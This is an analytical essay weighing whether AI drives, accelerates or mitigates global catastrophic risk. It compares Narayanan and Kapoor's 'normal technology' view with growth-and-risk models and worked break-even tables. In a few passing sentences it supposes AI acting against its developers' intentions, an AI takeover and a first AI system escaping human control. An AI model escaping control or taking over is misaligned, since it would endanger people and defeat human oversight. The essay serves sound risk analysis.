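People who see AI as a main driver rely on three premises:

1. AI creates new ways to kill on a huge scale.
2. AI makes war, hunger and climate stress worse all at once.
3. AI changes faster than institutions can adapt.

The Lancet Commission supports the claim that AI is a main driver, although the journal's editorial said that the likelihood of extinction from AI or nuclear war "remains low", according to Common Dreams. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a survey of research on solar flares, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI, concluded that AI probably poses the highest risk of the four, but did not rank it against war or climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI worsens several older dangers together. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark writes that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as much as he expects. The essay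 *Radical Optionality* says that regulators built for slower change "struggle to keep up".

Critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that nobody knows how likely the new dangers are (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers do with car accidents, and no precise model for calculating the odds, as poker players have in the rules of the game. They therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

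Narayanan and Kapoor also separate two kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk "speculative" when research could show that the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developers' intentions is speculative in this sense. They think nuclear war is different because more research is unlikely to tell us whether one will happen.

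This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for AI, but not to treat the risk as zero. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the best estimate for now is 5%. The odds of a nuclear war between great powers are also largely a matter of judgement, since there has never been one.

Another objection is that many of the new dangers are not compound risks. An AI takeover of a peaceful, well-fed world would have a single cause. Suppose the total risk is 10%, of which AI causes 2 percentage points by itself and another 0.5 by making older drivers worse. AI's share is then 25%. If the catastrophes that AI causes alone are left out, its share falls to 0.5 points out of 8, or 6%. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how dangers interact, but not for estimating how much safer the world would be without AI. Some of the new dangers are also compound risks, since an engineered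 virus would kill more people where they were already hungry.

Even if AI worsens every older driver, it may not worsen any of them much. Electricity and the internet also reached every part of society. But small effects can compound if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose it takes a food shortage, a border war, a nuclear attack and a failed relief effort, and AI makes each step 8% more likely once the one before has happened. The chance of the whole sequence rises by 36%, and AI accounts for 26% of the resulting risk, just above the threshold for a main driver. If AI still makes the first three steps more likely but makes the relief effort 8% less likely to fail, it accounts for only 14%. AI's wide reach therefore matters most if nearly all its effects are harmful.

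Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people put AI to use much more slowly than researchers improve it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

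But institutions also face people who use AI against them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Speed can also cause failures without an attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported another weekly rise in computer failures in *AI #195* (November 2026). Most came with assurances that AI had overloaded the system or an urgent security patch had crashed it, and that nobody had attacked it.

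### The case for a minor accelerant

The opposing argument starts from what has already happened:

1. War, hunger and climate stress already kill people, by mechanisms that researchers have observed.
2. AI's measured additions to these dangers are small.
3. The political causes of catastrophe are older than AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this position. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades and people to stay in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They worry less about catastrophe than about inequality, lost jobs and the erosion of trust, with AI as an "amplifier of existing instabilities". Kasirzadeh describes a similar slow erosion, but her account relies more on attackers such as hackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt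 that the slow harms would lead to extinction.

They do not estimate AI's share of the risk. They also leave out military AI because its secrecy and special dynamics need deeper analysis, and this omission is a serious gap in any judgement about global catastrophe.

Climate change and war, the older drivers, have a long record. The Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams, all of them before today's AI. Known mechanisms explain how these drivers kill millions, but researchers rely on models to estimate how they might kill hundreds of millions. Even so, people have seen burned cities, failed harvests and export bans, whereas no AI system has held out against a determined attempt to shut it down. The evidence is therefore better for the older drivers, but that does not show that AI's share of the risk is small,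 because the shares overlap.

It is also too early to conclude much from the small effects measured so far, because ChatGPT appeared only about four years ago. If AI carried a 1% risk of global catastrophe every year, the chance of four years without one would still be 96%. At 0.01% a year, it would be 99.96%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one.

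The AI of those years may also be a poor guide to what comes next. Mowshowitz thinks we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continue, though he adds, "We also might not." Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. An August 2026 essay in their list *At a glance* argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could test their view. They expected AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions have failed or soon will. The experiment in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers seems to support this argument. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that donations are a weak test, because people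 often give to charity willingly. It remains unclear whether AI could persuade an official to do something dangerous.

Small additions can greatly change the risk in a fragile system. Suppose yearly food losses follow a bell curve, and a global famine begins only when they reach three standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 740 years. If AI raises the average by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in the yearly figures, famine comes about once in 390 years, and AI accounts for 47% of the risk. If AI lowers the average by the same amount, famine comes about once in 1,500 years. Fragility therefore makes both the harms and the benefits of AI more important. Real losses probably include more extreme years than a bell curve predicts, which would make both effects smaller.

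The political causes are older than AI, but AI could change politics too, for instance through rivalry between the United States and China. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, because a power station accident mainly hurts the country where it happens. They expect careless civilian use of AI to hurt mainly the country responsible, which gives governments little reason to race. The argument is fairly good for civilian uses such as hospitals and banks, but it doesn't address AI weapons.

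Their optimism also depends on what governments do. They want governments to build resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws. They prefer this to restricting who can have advanced AI, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. In the *AI as Normal Technology* slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan summed up preparations for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

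In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that its economic effects have been slow, but considers its dangers unusual because even developers don't know which abilities will emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have adapted before. When computer worms first spread, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and better software and testing later reduced the danger. But they also say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They doubt that the US government is good at the work required, and by May 2026 they were calling its record on resilience "underwhelming". If the government fails, AI's share of the risk could be larger than their general view suggests.

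### The case for a mitigating factor

The most hopeful argument compares AI's dangers with those the world already faces:

1. AI improves forecasts, energy and medicine.
2. Faster progress shortens the time people spend exposed to existing dangers.
3. AI's own dangers are smaller than those it removes.

*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* partly supports the argument that AI is a mitigating factor, even though it ranks AI as the greatest of the four risks it considers. It suggests that AI could reduce the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar flares. Stern and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could reduce emissions. Neither source shows that AI's benefits outweigh its harms.

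The benefits may arrive late or not at all. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad", and that the effects will take decades. However quickly AI designs a new drug, it still needs trials on people. Since attackers face fewer of these delays, some harms could arrive well before most of the benefits. But millions of Indian farmers have already received AI monsoon forecasts, and Google has added language models to tools that find flaws in open-source software.

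The claim about exposure to existing dangers depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a situation, so it grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth over ten years than over nine. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation, and waiting in the old one doesn't increase it. An entry on the EA Forum traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Nuclear weapons on high alert create a state risk, whereas the first AI system able to escape human control might create a step risk.

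If AI ends a state risk sooner, it can make people safer overall even though building it is dangerous. The economist Philip Trammell and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have studied a broader version of this idea that covers economic growth and technology in general. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has technology powerful enough to destroy itself but is not rich enough to be willing to pay for safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve humanity's chances of surviving this period.

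Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster progress might reduce the total risk:

- **Less time at each level of technology.** Suppose one level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year until a better technology removes it. If people spend 20 years at that level, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, they spend 10 years there and the risk is just under 10%.
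- **More willingness to pay for safety.** As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as wealth grows, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

The theory does not imply that faster progress is always safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim applies to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology equally, whereas AI might improve weapons before it improves defences. Faster progress also shortens exposure to a state risk without making the step safer. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may be high, because halting progress is not safe once a dangerous technology exists.

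A more basic objection is that the same progress also arms states. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 paper, one participant argued that fear of being conquered can drive governments to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The theory assumes a planner who chooses how much to spend on safety, whereas real governments compete. Progress might still bring useful defences before rivals agree to limit their weapons. Another participant asked why many of the graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, written with advice from Trammell, concludes that some objections are strong and that the paper should not change people's views much. The 2020 paper is better used to show that delay has a downside than to estimate how large it is.

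### How safe AI would have to be

An invented example shows how the cost of delay compares with AI's own danger. Suppose the existing risk of a global catastrophe is 0.2% a year. Over 75 years, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.998⁷⁵ = 13.9%

If AI halves the yearly risk after 15 years, the total falls to:

1 − (0.998¹⁵ × 0.999⁶⁰) = 8.6%

But building that AI might itself cause a catastrophe, with a one-time risk r. The world must now avoid both dangers, so AI reduces the total risk only if:

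(1 − r) × (1 − 0.086) > 1 − 0.139

So r must be below about 5.8%. This break-even point is slightly higher than the difference between 13.9% and 8.6% because some worlds that suffered an AI catastrophe would have suffered a different one anyway.

In this example, AI is a mitigating factor if r is below 5.8%, a minor accelerant if r is between 5.8% and about 10.9%, and a main driver if r is higher. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% for an AI catastrophe would make AI a mitigating factor, while the specialists' 12% would make it a main driver. The groups' odds for other catastrophes imply an existing risk closer to 0.1% a year, which would lower the break-even point to about 3%, still between their two estimates for AI.

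The break-even point also depends on how much AI helps and how soon:

| AI's effect on the existing yearly risk | Total over 75 years, without AI's own risk | Highest one-time risk that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it after 15 years | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Halves it after 45 years | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Cuts it by a tenth after 15 years | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| Raises it by a tenth after 15 years | 15.0% | None |

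In the last row, AI helps states arm themselves more than it helps keep the peace, so it makes the world more dangerous even if r is zero.

The risk r applies only if people build the AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates the chance that people create superintelligence this century from the chance of catastrophe afterwards. Someone who puts the chance of creating it at 50% and the overall risk from it at 5% believes that r is 10%, well above the break-even point.

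AI might add a risk that continues every year rather than a one-time risk, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. In the example, AI lowers the existing risk by 0.1 percentage points a year, so a new risk of 0.1% a year would cancel that benefit from then on. The argument that AI is a mitigating factor is therefore much stronger if AI's main danger comes from a single transition than if AI permanently gives attackers more power.

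### Facts, periods and ways of counting

Some of these disagreements are about how the world works, but others come from the choice of question:

| Question | What the disagreement concerns |
|---|---|
| Does AI help attackers more than defenders? | Facts |
| How quickly will its benefits spread? | Facts |
| Does AI's own danger come once or every year? | Facts |
| Do the next 30 years matter, or the next 75? | Period |
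| Does "catastrophe" mean extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity? | Outcome |
| Does an AI takeover of a peaceful world count as a compound risk? | Counting |
| Does an attack count towards AI's share if it also needed the internet? | Counting |
| Do AI's benefits reduce its share? | Counting |

Researchers can make progress on the factual questions, for example by testing newer models in laboratories or tracking how quickly hospitals fix security flaws, but better evidence would not settle the other questions.

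The choice of period alone can change the answer. Suppose AI's one-time risk is 5% and falls within the first 30 years, and everything else is as in the first row of the break-even table:

| Period | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | AI's share | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5.8% | 9.2% | 37% | Main driver |
| 60 years | 11.3% | 11.9% | 5% | Minor accelerant |
| 75 years | 13.9% | 13.2% | −6% | Mitigating factor |

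AI's benefits take time to make up for the danger of the transition. A government planning for the next 30 years could therefore call AI a driver of risk while a philosopher considering the next 75 calls it a mitigating factor, even if they agree on every fact.

The choice of outcome matters too, since forecasters give AI a larger role in extinction than in the death of a tenth of humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an "internet risk", because the same defences work whether or not attackers use AI. That is sensible advice about prevention, but an attack that would have failed without AI still counts towards the risk attributable to AI, and it can count towards the internet's share too.

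Whether to subtract AI's benefits from its harms depends on the purpose of the estimate. In the example, AI's share of the risk over 75 years is −6% if its benefits are counted and 24% if they are not. The net figure is the right one for deciding whether the world would be safer without AI. A safety regulator may reasonably look at the harms alone, because it can often reduce them without giving up the benefits.
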